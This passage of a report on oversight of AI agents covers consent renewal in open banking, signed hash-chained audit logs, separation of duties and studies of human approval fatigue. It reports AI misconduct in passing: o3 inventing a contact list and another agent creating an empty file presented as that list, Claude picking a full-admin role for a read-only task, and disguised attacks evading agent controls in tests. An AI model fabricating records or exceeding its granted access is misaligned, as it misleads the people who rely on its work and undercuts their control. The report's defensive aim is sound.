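Each new permission requires another request to the customer, and FDX warns that repeated requests cause consent fatigue, which undermines the value of delegating work to an agent. If customers approve everything without reading it, requiring their consent creates a record but does little to protect them.

Under UK Open Banking, customers now have to do much less to keep a service connected when nothing has changed. They used to have to log in at their bank every 90 days. According to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*, one trade association said services were losing around 20 to 40 percent of customers at that point. The figure comes from the industry that wanted the rule removed, and it doesn't show how many of those customers had meant to leave. The FCA dropped the login requirement in 2021,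 but services still have to get the customer's agreement every 90 days.

Open Banking Limited's *AIS Consent Dashboard* (2025), a draft guideline, describes this lighter step. The customer confirms only with the service, and the data, purpose and end date stay the same. The service must make the options to continue and to stop equally prominent, and it must not read any data until the customer confirms. Customers can confirm several connections together. Someone with accounts at five banks linked to one service would then see about four requests a year instead of 20.

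Many customers will probably confirm these renewals by habit. That risk is tolerable because a careless answer only prolongs access the customer once chose. A request for balances still sends the customer to the bank's login page, which is now rare enough to stand out. The EU laws similarly reduce the number of requests. The GDPR doesn't require new consent for a compatible purpose, and Article 25 of the AI Act doesn't apply to a change that leaves a system outside the high-risk categories.

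This reply works less well for an assistant whose purpose changes with every question, since many of its requests would be for new data. FDX mentions time limits on what a customer delegates and stronger authentication for risky actions. A customer could let the assistant renew existing permissions for a year but not approve new ones. The assistant in FDX's example could then have kept the bank account connected but would have had to ask the customer before sharing the investment accounts.

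## Records that several organisations can check: the Australian framework and related designs

A company that has to demonstrate compliance, as the GDPR requires, needs records that other people will believe. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that it doesn't require cryptographic protection against later changes. When agents work across two companies, each company holds only part of the evidence. In the running example, the manufacturer knows who asked for access to the bank balances, and the supplier knows which balances its finance system released. If they later disagree about what they approved, neither has much reason to accept the other's records.

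*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) examines what companies would need in order to settle such disagreements. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote it for the Australian government, drawing on published research and conversations with companies. The report lists possible controls for each kind of failure but leaves the choice to the companies using the agents.

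### Three tiers of shared rules

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three tiers according to the rules that bind every agent involved.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | Why it is hard to find who caused an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | The manufacturer's purchasing and accounts agents | The evidence is spread across several agents |
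| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared agreement | The manufacturer's agent and the supplier's agent | Each company's logs stop at its own boundary |
| Open environment | Nobody sets rules for all the agents | A purchasing agent that finds an unknown seller online | The other agent may have no verifiable owner |

Even inside one company, a complete log may not show who was at fault. Suppose the accounts agent describes a supplier's balance as "low", the purchasing agent postpones an order, and a planning agent halts a production line. Each step might be reasonable given the information the agent received, with the harm coming from the combination. Investigators may also identify the agent but not the person responsible for it, because several employees share its login. The company can fix that by giving each running copy of an agent its own identity and a named owner.

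Two companies' logs may both be accurate and still be impossible to match up. A manufacturer's log might identify its purchasing agent by an internal number, while the supplier's log shows only that a request came from the manufacturer. The companies can solve this by agreeing on shared identifiers.

In an open environment, an agent can break a promise and come back under another name. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. Technical standards for verifiable agent identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities. A manufacturer that wants usable evidence should therefore sign an agreement with a supplier before connecting their agents. The agreement keeps the integration in the federated tier.

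### What goes into a shared record

For the federated tier, Reid and colleagues suggest an identity system that links each agent to a company the other side can verify, and a shared log that reveals tampering. Each company would also digitally sign the records of what its own agents did. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it.

A signature commits the signer to the record, although it "does not prove the action happened", as Reid and colleagues put it. If the manufacturer signs a statement that its agent read one balance, and the supplier's system shows that it read twelve, the manufacturer can't easily deny making the false statement.

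A record's existence is weak evidence that it is true. In 2025, in AI Village, an experiment in which agents share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file named as if it held the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A signature would have shown which agent created the file, but a reader would still have had to open it to find that it was empty.

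For the bank balances, the shared log could contain an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Integration | The manufacturer's purchasing agent and the supplier's finance system |
| Old scope | Create orders and read invoices |
| New scope | The old scope, plus read the previous day's closing balance of one named account before any order above $50,000 |
| Reason | To check that the supplier can pay for materials |
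| Proposer | A named engineer at the manufacturer, and any agent that helped with the draft |
| Approvers | The manufacturer's purchasing and security managers, and the supplier's finance director |
| Policy version | Version 7, replacing version 6 |
| Start and expiry | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| Signatures | The manufacturer's and the supplier's |

Including both scopes lets a reader see the widening without looking up the previous policy. The new scope specifies a closing balance because two companies can define "balance" differently, and one might include an unused overdraft.

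The policy version connects the approval to what the agent later does. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a long negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If the log also recorded the policy version behind each action, an investigator could immediately see that the agent had used an outdated one.

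### How a hash chain exposes a later alteration

Signatures protect individual entries, while a hash chain protects their order and makes it harder to remove one. A hash, like the one that ties an approval to its draft in Lee and Lee's design, is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can feasibly find a different text that produces the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

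*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = *H*(text of entry *n*, *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

Here *H* is the function that computes the hash, and *h*<sub>*n*</sub> is the code for entry *n*. The table shows three entries with invented four-character codes, though real codes are much longer.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launch: create orders and read invoices | None | 4f2a |
| 2 | Widening: also read the balance of one account | 4f2a | 91c7 |
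| 3 | Narrowing: stop reading balances | 91c7 | d03e |

Suppose the agent read the balances of every account, and someone at the manufacturer later tries to cover this up by changing "one account" in entry 2 to "all accounts". The altered text produces a different code, such as e85b. Entry 3 still contains 91c7, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch, because entry 3 would then come directly after entry 1 without containing its code.

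A more careful forger would also recalculate the code for entry 3, so the whole chain matched again. The supplier's signatures would expose this, because the forger couldn't produce new ones for the altered entries. But if only the manufacturer had signed, someone with access to its key could rebuild and re-sign the whole chain. Deleting entry 3 would be even easier, because no later entry refers to it.

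The supplier can guard against both by keeping its own copy of the latest code. If it holds d03e and the manufacturer presents a chain that ends in anything else, the supplier knows someone has changed or shortened the log. The companies could email each other the latest code every evening, or lodge it with an independent timestamping service. Brömme, a security researcher, observes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) that without an outside copy, people still have to trust whoever runs the log.

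*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies a hash chain to requests between companies. For every request it allows, the receiving company logs the agent, its language model, the time and the tool, and signs the entry. This is useful for the bank balances because the supplier keeps the log and has the most to lose from a leak. But the supplier also holds the signing key and could rewrite the log, so the manufacturer would want its own copy of the latest hash to detect changes.

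Signed logs can also protect a wrongly accused company. *AUDITA* (2026) traces this idea to PeerReview, an earlier system in which computers signed every message and witnesses checked the logs. A computer that followed the rules could always disprove a false accusation. Similarly, if the manufacturer claimed that the supplier had agreed to share every account, the supplier could produce the entry for one account, signed by the manufacturer.

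### Finding an entry that nobody wrote

A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered it. If an engineer gives the agent access to a second account without logging the change, entries 1 to 3 still match. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that tested this with 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's activity log. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

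The supplier is well placed to keep such a separate log, because its finance system answers every request for a balance. One signed request for the second account and a complete list of approvals are enough to prove a breach. Proving that no breach happened is much harder, because the supplier would need records that would have captured any possible breach. Its finance system can't detect the purchasing agent passing a balance to another agent inside the manufacturer.

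Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure for finding gaps:

*C* = *M* / *N*

*N* is the number of events the log should contain, and *M* is the number for which it contains a valid record. Suppose the policy decision point loaded twelve new policy versions in a year, and the log contains approvals for eleven of them. Coverage is 11/12, or about 92 percent, and someone needs to find out how the twelfth version went live. The count of twelve has to come from a source other than the approval log, because an auditor who took it from that log would find eleven approvals for eleven changes and report 100 percent.

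Brömme also separates what each kind of evidence supports from what a reader still has to trust.

| Evidence | What it supports | What the reader has to trust | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The text matches the version originally recorded | Someone kept the full text | That the text is true or complete |
| Signature | A particular key signed the entry | The key belongs to the stated signer and nobody stole it | That the signer was honest or had authority |
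| Outside timestamp | The entry existed by a certain time | The timestamping service | When the event itself happened |
| Recorded approval | A decision exists for a specific policy version | The approver held the right role that day | That the approver understood the consequences |

Brömme didn't test the conceptual model on a working system, but its distinctions are practical. If a thief signs entry 2 with the finance director's stolen key, every cryptographic check passes. The manufacturer would need another way to confirm the approval, such as calling the director on a known number.

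An auditing agent doesn't remove the need for trust, because someone could mislead or misconfigure it like any other agent. Brömme recommends giving it separate keys and a separate way of collecting records, and having people regularly compare a sample of its findings with the original records.

### What dividing the roles achieved in a test

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested a smaller system in which no program could both propose an action and authorise it. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks for a person's approval. An executor carries out only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor regularly reviews an append-only ledger, where programs can add entries but can't change old ones. The agent can't edit the gate, its rules or the ledger.

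Jing wrote 313 test cases and ran them on eight versions of the system. The cases included 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 simulated faults, such as a missing policy file. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised actions that could have run.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
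|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple rules about commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, a final file check and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, an ordinary operating-system control that limits which files a program can change, stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past the four roles. The final file check made no difference to these attacks, although it did help against changes made after approval. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent of the sandbox would be a token that can open only the approved account, whatever the policy gate decides.

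The sandbox also caused all six refusals of legitimate tasks. The gate permitted work in some places where the sandbox blocked it, so the company running the system could presumably avoid some refusals by matching the two sets of limits.

The 7.7 percent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran relevant attacks against the real one, 5 of 66 had an effect, almost the same rate. However, they weren't the attacks the simulation had predicted would succeed, so the close agreement is partly luck. Everything ran on one computer, and Jing did not test agents that help each other get around the rules.

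No human approvers took part. Whenever the gate asked for a person's approval, Jing counted the action as approved, a cautious assumption for a system that may run unattended. The results therefore concern the separation of programs and don't show how much protection the purchasing manager or finance director would add.

The test also showed that the ledger lost records when several programs wrote to it at the same time. It lost 9.7 percent with two programs and 31.3 percent with eight. No attacker was involved, and a hash chain built later from the surviving entries would have appeared intact. Jing fixed the fault by making programs take turns, which eliminated the losses in later tests but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Separately, software reading the ledger skipped damaged lines without warning, so someone had to count them to know that anything was missing.

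Searches of the ledger slowed as it grew. Finding the oldest record among 50,000 took about two thirds of a second before Jing improved the search. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill a ledger of that size within a month or two. Because changes of scope are rare, the manufacturer and supplier could keep approvals in a small separate log that people can read in full. Each action would then need only the number of the policy version that allowed it.

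### Keeping other companies' business out of the log

A log that several companies can check may reveal too much to some of them. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) give the example of an airline that needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption. Three competing hotels offer 120, 100 and 80 rooms. The airline has to compare all the offers, but no hotel should see a rival's price or learn how many rooms the airline still needs.

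Eberhardt and Habiba of IBM set out to study a shared record of agents' conversations, but once they applied these limits, each hotel could see only its own exchange with the airline. Only the airline could see all three exchanges and a private record connecting them. Three separate signed logs would contain the same evidence if the airline also kept the connecting record, and the study measured no advantage over separate logs. Part of the system runs as a prototype, but the controls on commercial commitments are only a design.

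A log shared only by the manufacturer and supplier is therefore probably enough for them. The supplier might have forty customers, and each would see only its own log. If the supplier changed something that affected them all, such as the label on its balance field, it would have to add an entry to each of the forty logs, and no customer could tell whether the others had received theirs. An auditor with access to all forty could check, if the supplier agreed.

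Even a log shared by only two companies may contain information that one of them would rather keep private. The stated reason for reading the balance is harmless, but the manufacturer's internal discussion might mention a rumour that the supplier is about to fail. The manufacturer can keep that discussion in its own files and put only a hash of it in the shared log. If a court later asks for the document, it can use the hash to check whether the manufacturer has altered it since.

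*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* similarly stores hashes of the details an agent sends to a tool. Hashing hides a long document well, but a short value is easy to guess. If someone knows that a hash represents a whole-dollar balance between zero and $10 million, a computer can try every possibility in seconds. The companies can prevent this by appending a long random number to the value before hashing it and sharing that number only with people who may see the balance.

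An approved message can also reveal more than its sender intended. In the hotel case, a rival has offered 580 dirhams a room, so the airline asks one hotel to lower its price to 560. The message doesn't mention the rival, but the hotel could infer that the airline has a cheaper option. The manufacturer's log has the same weakness. If the manufacturer asks to lower the threshold for balance checks from $50,000 to $5,000, the supplier may conclude that the manufacturer is losing confidence in its finances. No access control can prevent this, because the supplier has to see the threshold to approve it.

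### When a record makes someone accountable

Many companies don't yet have complete records to share. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Asked in general terms, 84 percent said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent took. The security company Illumio published the survey, which covered ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026).

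The answers are the respondents' own assessments, and Illumio has a commercial interest in the subject. The difference between the two answers is still informative, because the same people gave both and the difference reflects poorly on them. An investigation involving two companies needs good records from both. If 49 percent of companies had good records, and those companies were just as likely as others to have partners with good records, both companies could audit fully in only about 24 percent of partnerships.

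A complete record is of little use if nobody reads it. Knight Capital's system sent 97 warning emails before the market opened, and no one acted on them. For the bank balances, the supplier could ask its finance director to compare the approvals with the finance system's log each month. An automatic alert for any read outside the approved account would be faster, as long as a particular person is responsible for responding.

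That person also needs the authority to stop the agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to pause an agent's work, withdraw its access to tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. The supplier's finance director should be able to cut off the purchasing agent without first getting the manufacturer's consent. The supplier has to rely on the contract for balances the agent has already read.

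The contract also determines whether a breach has consequences. Nobody can dismiss an agent or make it pay damages, so a company or a person has to bear the costs. The manufacturer and supplier could agree in advance who pays if the agent reads the wrong account, and which log they will rely on in a dispute. Otherwise, the supplier might be left with the loss even if the record shows exactly what happened.

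Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for the outcome, and that the security chief should answer for what the agent can access and how quickly the company can stop it. At the manufacturer, the purchasing manager would have to justify wanting the balances, and the security manager would have to explain how the agent got into a second account. This division seems sensible because each manager answers for something they can control.

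It works less well when several reasonable decisions combine to cause harm. If the supplier relabels an account and the manufacturer's agent then reads it under a valid rule, neither of the manufacturer's managers made the decisive mistake. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to roles in advance, so that someone has to deal with the damage even if nobody is clearly at fault. The log should identify that person separately from the approvers, because otherwise the companies may blame whoever signed last.

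The expiry date gives both companies a regular reason to check the log. On 28 February, the agent loses access to the balance unless the approvers renew the permission. Before renewing it, they can ask the purchasing manager how often the agent read the balance and whether it changed any orders. If the agent read it 60 times and the manufacturer never changed an order, the supplier has a good argument for letting the permission lapse.

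## Whether human approval catches bad changes

A signed approval record proves that the supplier's finance director agreed to share the bank balance, but it doesn't show whether the director would have refused a bad request. Separation of duties is worth the delay only if the second person catches some bad changes. Critics of formal approval argue that approval by people outside a team slows its work and prevents few failures.

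### The case against outside approval

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. Its *State of DevOps 2019* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) is part of a series that collected data from more than 31,000 professionals over six years. The 2019 edition examined organisations where an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, had to approve significant changes. Respondents from these organisations were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often.

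DORA's explanation is that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to go wrong. *Accelerate*, an earlier book that analyzed the 2014 to 2017 surveys, reported a similar result. According to the passage quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and had "no correlation with change fail rate". One sentence in the 2019 report seems to link heavyweight approval to fewer failures, but it conflicts with the book and the rest of the report's discussion.

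These are correlations, and poor performance may lead organisations to set up approval boards rather than result from them. DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after a bad release. DORA's measure of performance also includes speed, so any process that adds a two-week wait will make a team look worse.

The surveys also concern software delivery, not access rights. A change usually counts as failed if it breaks a service or needs an urgent fix, and an overly broad permission does neither. By that measure, Drift's connection to Cloudflare's Salesforce system would have counted as a success until the attackers used it.

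The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analysed records of more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Change advisory boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes still led to incidents 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for all changes.

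The FCA questioned whether such boards provide much assurance, and suggested that many mainly coordinate changes instead of checking them. But the boards handled the most complicated changes, which might have failed even more often without them. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old also had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones.

DORA is less opposed to approval than the 2.6 figure suggests. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still rests on the 2019 findings. It recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch errors early. This peer review satisfies separation of duties, which DORA supports. The guidance also advises teams to flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny rather than treat all changes equally. It leaves outside boards a role in business decisions, such as whether to accept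 more risk for an earlier release.

An engineer's teammate can check that a new rule for sharing bank balances names the right agent and account, but can't decide for the supplier whether a customer should see the supplier's cash position. So someone outside the team has to be involved, even if that takes longer.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

People who work with agents approve requests far more often than change boards meet. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

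A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that Claude Code's users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. If two in every hundred commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent, which is more than the users do. Someone who rejected three in every hundred at random would have the same approval rate as the users but would miss almost all the dangerous commands. To tell careful review from random rejection, somebody has to know which commands were dangerous.

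Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through the session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

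This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests when they have to approve many in a row. The exact rate may not apply elsewhere, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer whose company's data was at stake. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaced most of the prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

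Frequent prompts can also lead people to widen an agent's permissions permanently. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A user who clicks "don't ask again" to save time makes a lasting change to the agent's scope without a second person's approval, a stated reason or an end date.

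Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle such requests. The practitioners oversee agents by setting limits in advance, watching the work as it happens or reviewing the results afterwards. How closely they look depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

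Companies are already replacing human approval of individual actions with software, as OpenAI did for most changes to plugin tools. Automated checks can even catch some cases where an agent's scope widens. At Anthropic, for example, auto mode detected that Claude had chosen a role with full administrative control of the account when someone had asked it to set up read-only access to billing data.

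Auto mode's errors are a reason to keep people involved in setting the limits, though. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, auto mode missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A written policy would make that judgement easier, because it states what somebody agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

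### When an agent asks for more than the task needs

A request for too much data is a better comparison for the bank balances than a dangerous command, because it can look helpful, while a dangerous command looks wrong to anyone who reads it closely. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such requests on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

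Each participant used one of three systems. One group approved or refused each action individually. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had flagged as doubtful, which included all seven that overstepped. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information.

| System | Overstepping actions blocked | People who approved the bank request when asked |
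|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 12 of 34 |
| Approve what a model flags | 53.9% | 18 of 44 |
| Set rules in advance | About 40% | 15 of 23 |

The people who set rules got the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the agent's requests. Two of them had also set private information to "allow", so the agent read the bank transactions in 17 of 35 cases.

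Some of the difference between the groups comes from who saw the bank request. The ten people who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see it, so those who did were probably more permissive to begin with. This selection effect doesn't explain why the group as a whole blocked less. The comparison with people who approved every action is statistically reliable, but after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons, the one with the model-assisted group isn't. The study used no real money or data, and some of the people who set rules joined later without random assignment.

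A policy that requires the purchasing agent to "ask before reading balances" has the same weakness, because it leaves the decision to whichever employee is using the agent, usually someone who wants to finish an order. The approvers should name in the policy which account the agent may read and under what conditions, and refuse everything else.

An earlier user study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), also found that people gave agents access to too much data much more often than too little. Although 97 percent of participants gave too much access at least once, they were mostly cautious with sensitive data, and many became stricter after the agent made a mistake.

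### Reviews of existing access

Many companies periodically check which permissions their employees still need, typically by having managers confirm or revoke each one on a long list. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten specialists how much of the access in medium and large organisations was excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8 percent. They also cite a case study of a company in which reviewers revoked only 1.2 percent.

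Baumer and colleagues had 102 university students each review 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and students could identify them from a one-page description of each team's work. After the review, 21.6 percent of the remaining permissions were excessive. The average student therefore removed roughly 60 of the 80 excessive permissions, along with about ten that employees needed.

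That is much better than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test, probably because the tasks differed. The students knew they were looking for unneeded access, could expect to find plenty of it, and had a written standard to check permissions against. A manager at a real company often has none of these advantages. The students still worked quickly, averaging 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per permission.

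The students who spent longer weren't generally more accurate, although the six who finished within six minutes did noticeably worse. Better software may not help much either. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) tested a new review screen with 340 participants. The screen made five of seven tasks more efficient, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

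The students also tended to keep existing permissions. Baumer and colleagues suggest that this bias is stronger at work, because a manager who revokes access that someone needs gets a complaint and is clearly responsible. If the manager instead keeps access that nobody needs, no one notices, and everyone who approved it before shares the blame.

### How far these findings apply to a policy change

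There seems to be no published controlled study of how often company reviewers refuse over-broad changes to an agent's access. The closest studies involve different decisions.

| | Approving each action | Approving each policy change | Reviewing existing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Dozens or hundreds a day | Perhaps a few a month for one integration | Hundreds or thousands at once |
| What the reviewer sees | One request in the middle of other work | The old and new rules, and a reason for the change | A list of permissions, often with unclear names |
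| Time per decision | Seconds | Minutes or days | Often seconds |
| Closest evidence | Anthropic's planted commands and Yan's simulated day | The FCA's figures on change boards | Baumer and colleagues' student test |

The decline over 50 prompts shouldn't affect someone who reviews three policy changes a month. The bias towards existing access may even help, because the purchasing agent can't read balances yet, so the bias favours refusal. But the unequal consequences still apply, because a colleague with an urgent order will object the same day if the approver refuses, whereas a bad approval may cause no trouble for years.

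Claude Code's users also appear to pay more attention to larger proposals. They reject 39 percent of Claude's plans and 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan is more like a policy change than a permission request is, because it describes a whole piece of work. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the proposed code, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a security problem.

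### What a trust review should ask

Baumer and colleagues' students did fairly well with a written standard, and a trust review needs one too. A published example is FSI-CopilotGov's *Control 2.17*, which covers agents that work across two organisations' Microsoft systems. It is written for financial firms and refers to American banking and securities rules, but it has no official standing. It is on the website of a GitHub account called "judeper", and no regulator, bank or Microsoft team is listed as its author. The reviewer at the supplier could use it to ask five questions about the bank balances.

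| Question | What *Control 2.17* asks for | What the supplier should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the counterparty? | A named organisation, and a signed statement of who built the agent and who else handles the data | Whether the manufacturer's agent sends the balance to an outside company's language model |
| What could someone do with the new data? | The classes of data involved, with security and privacy reviews | Whether the manufacturer's own buyers could use a low balance to demand lower prices |
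| Would a narrower grant serve? | Access to only the required systems, for as few users or agents as possible | Whether a yes or no answer about one order would be enough |
| How can the supplier withdraw it? | Conditions for ending access, and a tested procedure for removing it | Who can cut off the agent, and whether the manufacturer will confirm in writing what happened to the balances it stored |
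| Who answers for it? | A named business owner | Which manager at the manufacturer will explain any misuse, and who at the supplier accepted the risk |

The question about a narrower grant is the most useful because a manager who is reluctant to block a colleague's project can approve a smaller version of it. The second question should cover honest employees as well as thieves, because the manufacturer's buyers negotiate prices with the supplier and would learn something valuable from the balance without anyone breaking a rule.

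*Control 2.17* also requires the firm to keep its answers up to date. At its strictest level, each counterparty must confirm its statements every quarter, and the firm automatically suspends access if a statement is outdated. This is useful, but the counterparty is still reporting on itself. Salesloft passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, but attackers still stole its customers' tokens.

Registering an outside tool server under *Control 2.17* takes eight steps and involves security, privacy, compliance and vendor-risk staff. Repeating all eight steps for every change would cause the delays that DORA warns about. The control has no shorter process for adding one class of data to an existing connection. For the bank balances, the supplier already knows the manufacturer, so the reviewer could confirm that the earlier answers still hold and concentrate on the new data and the narrower alternatives.

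The supplier should also ask how it will hear about later changes to the manufacturer's agent. The FCA found that most firms did not track their outside suppliers' changes, and that those suppliers often didn't tell customers about them.

### Which remedies have evidence

**Reviewing only widenings** would reduce the number of requests, and the drop from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's test suggests that the number matters. Baumer and colleagues suggest limiting periodic reviews to new or changed permissions, but they didn't test this. Fewer requests are not enough by themselves. In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked less.

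**Sorting requests by consequence** has somewhat better support. People distinguish between minor and serious requests. Among Yan's participants who decided on every action, 30 of 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on *Accelerate*, reports that requiring approval only for high-risk software changes had no significant correlation with performance. This suggests that selective approval avoids much of the delay, but not that it prevents more failures.

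The *Admin onboarding guide*, for an approval tool still in preview, shows one way a company could sort requests. A request qualifies for the quick "Express" route only if the answer to all six risk questions is no and the agent is for personal use. One sponsor, who can't be the person who made the request, can then approve it with a click. Other requests go to a board of reviewers, and the most serious need three approvals out of five by default. If an answer to a risk question later changes, the agent goes back for review. Security staff check a sample of the Express approvals. The guide reports no results, so it isn't known whether this catches more bad requests.

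A company that relies on sorting changes has to sort them correctly. If the form asks whether the agent can move money but not whether it can read financial data, a change that lets the agent read bank balances could go through the quick route.

**Expiry dates** lack direct tests, but they are attractive because a permission that nobody renews ends even if nobody notices a problem. Zscaler's Drift token might have been useless to the attackers if it had expired when the company stopped using Drift in July. However, renewal is another approval, and people may grant it by habit.

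The student study offers limited evidence about removing access by default. For a third of the students, the software had already selected "reject" for every permission. They revoked an average of 77 permissions, compared with 68 when nothing was selected, but their decisions were no more accurate. Expiry dates will probably remove some access that people need as well as some they don't. That is acceptable for the bank balances, because the purchasing team can ask for access again.

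**A second approver** should help if the two people judge the change separately. If each had the students' success rate of about 76 percent, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 94 percent of bad changes. At the 13.6 percent rate in Anthropic's test, they would catch only about 25 percent. Real reviewers' mistakes are often related, because they read the same explanation and may each rely on the other to check it. None of these studies measured pairs of reviewers. The company could ask each approver to write down the main risk before seeing the other's answer.

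Planted changes would let a company measure its own reviewers instead of relying on figures from students and paid testers. The limit on each reviewer's workload that Lee and Lee propose can't provide this measurement. Anthropic's test shows that planting requests is practical, but not that it improves reviewers' performance.

A small test can identify a reviewer who misses most over-broad changes. Suppose the supplier plants five such changes in a year. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of them on average has about a 92 percent chance of catching at least four. For a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent, the chance is well under 1 percent. The test is much less useful for telling a good reviewer from a fairly good one.

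The planted changes should resemble real mistakes, such as a rule that omits the agent's name or a relabelled balance field. The supplier also has to make sure that approving one has no effect. Anthropic altered only the text that testers saw, so no dangerous command could run. In a policy system, the publishing service could detect the planted draft and block it, and the log entry could be marked as a test once the reviewer has decided.

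If several reviewers miss the same planted change, the approval screen may be at fault. A reviewer has little chance of catching the problem if the screen shows "field class updated", but would notice it if the screen showed "forty customers will be able to read our bank balance".
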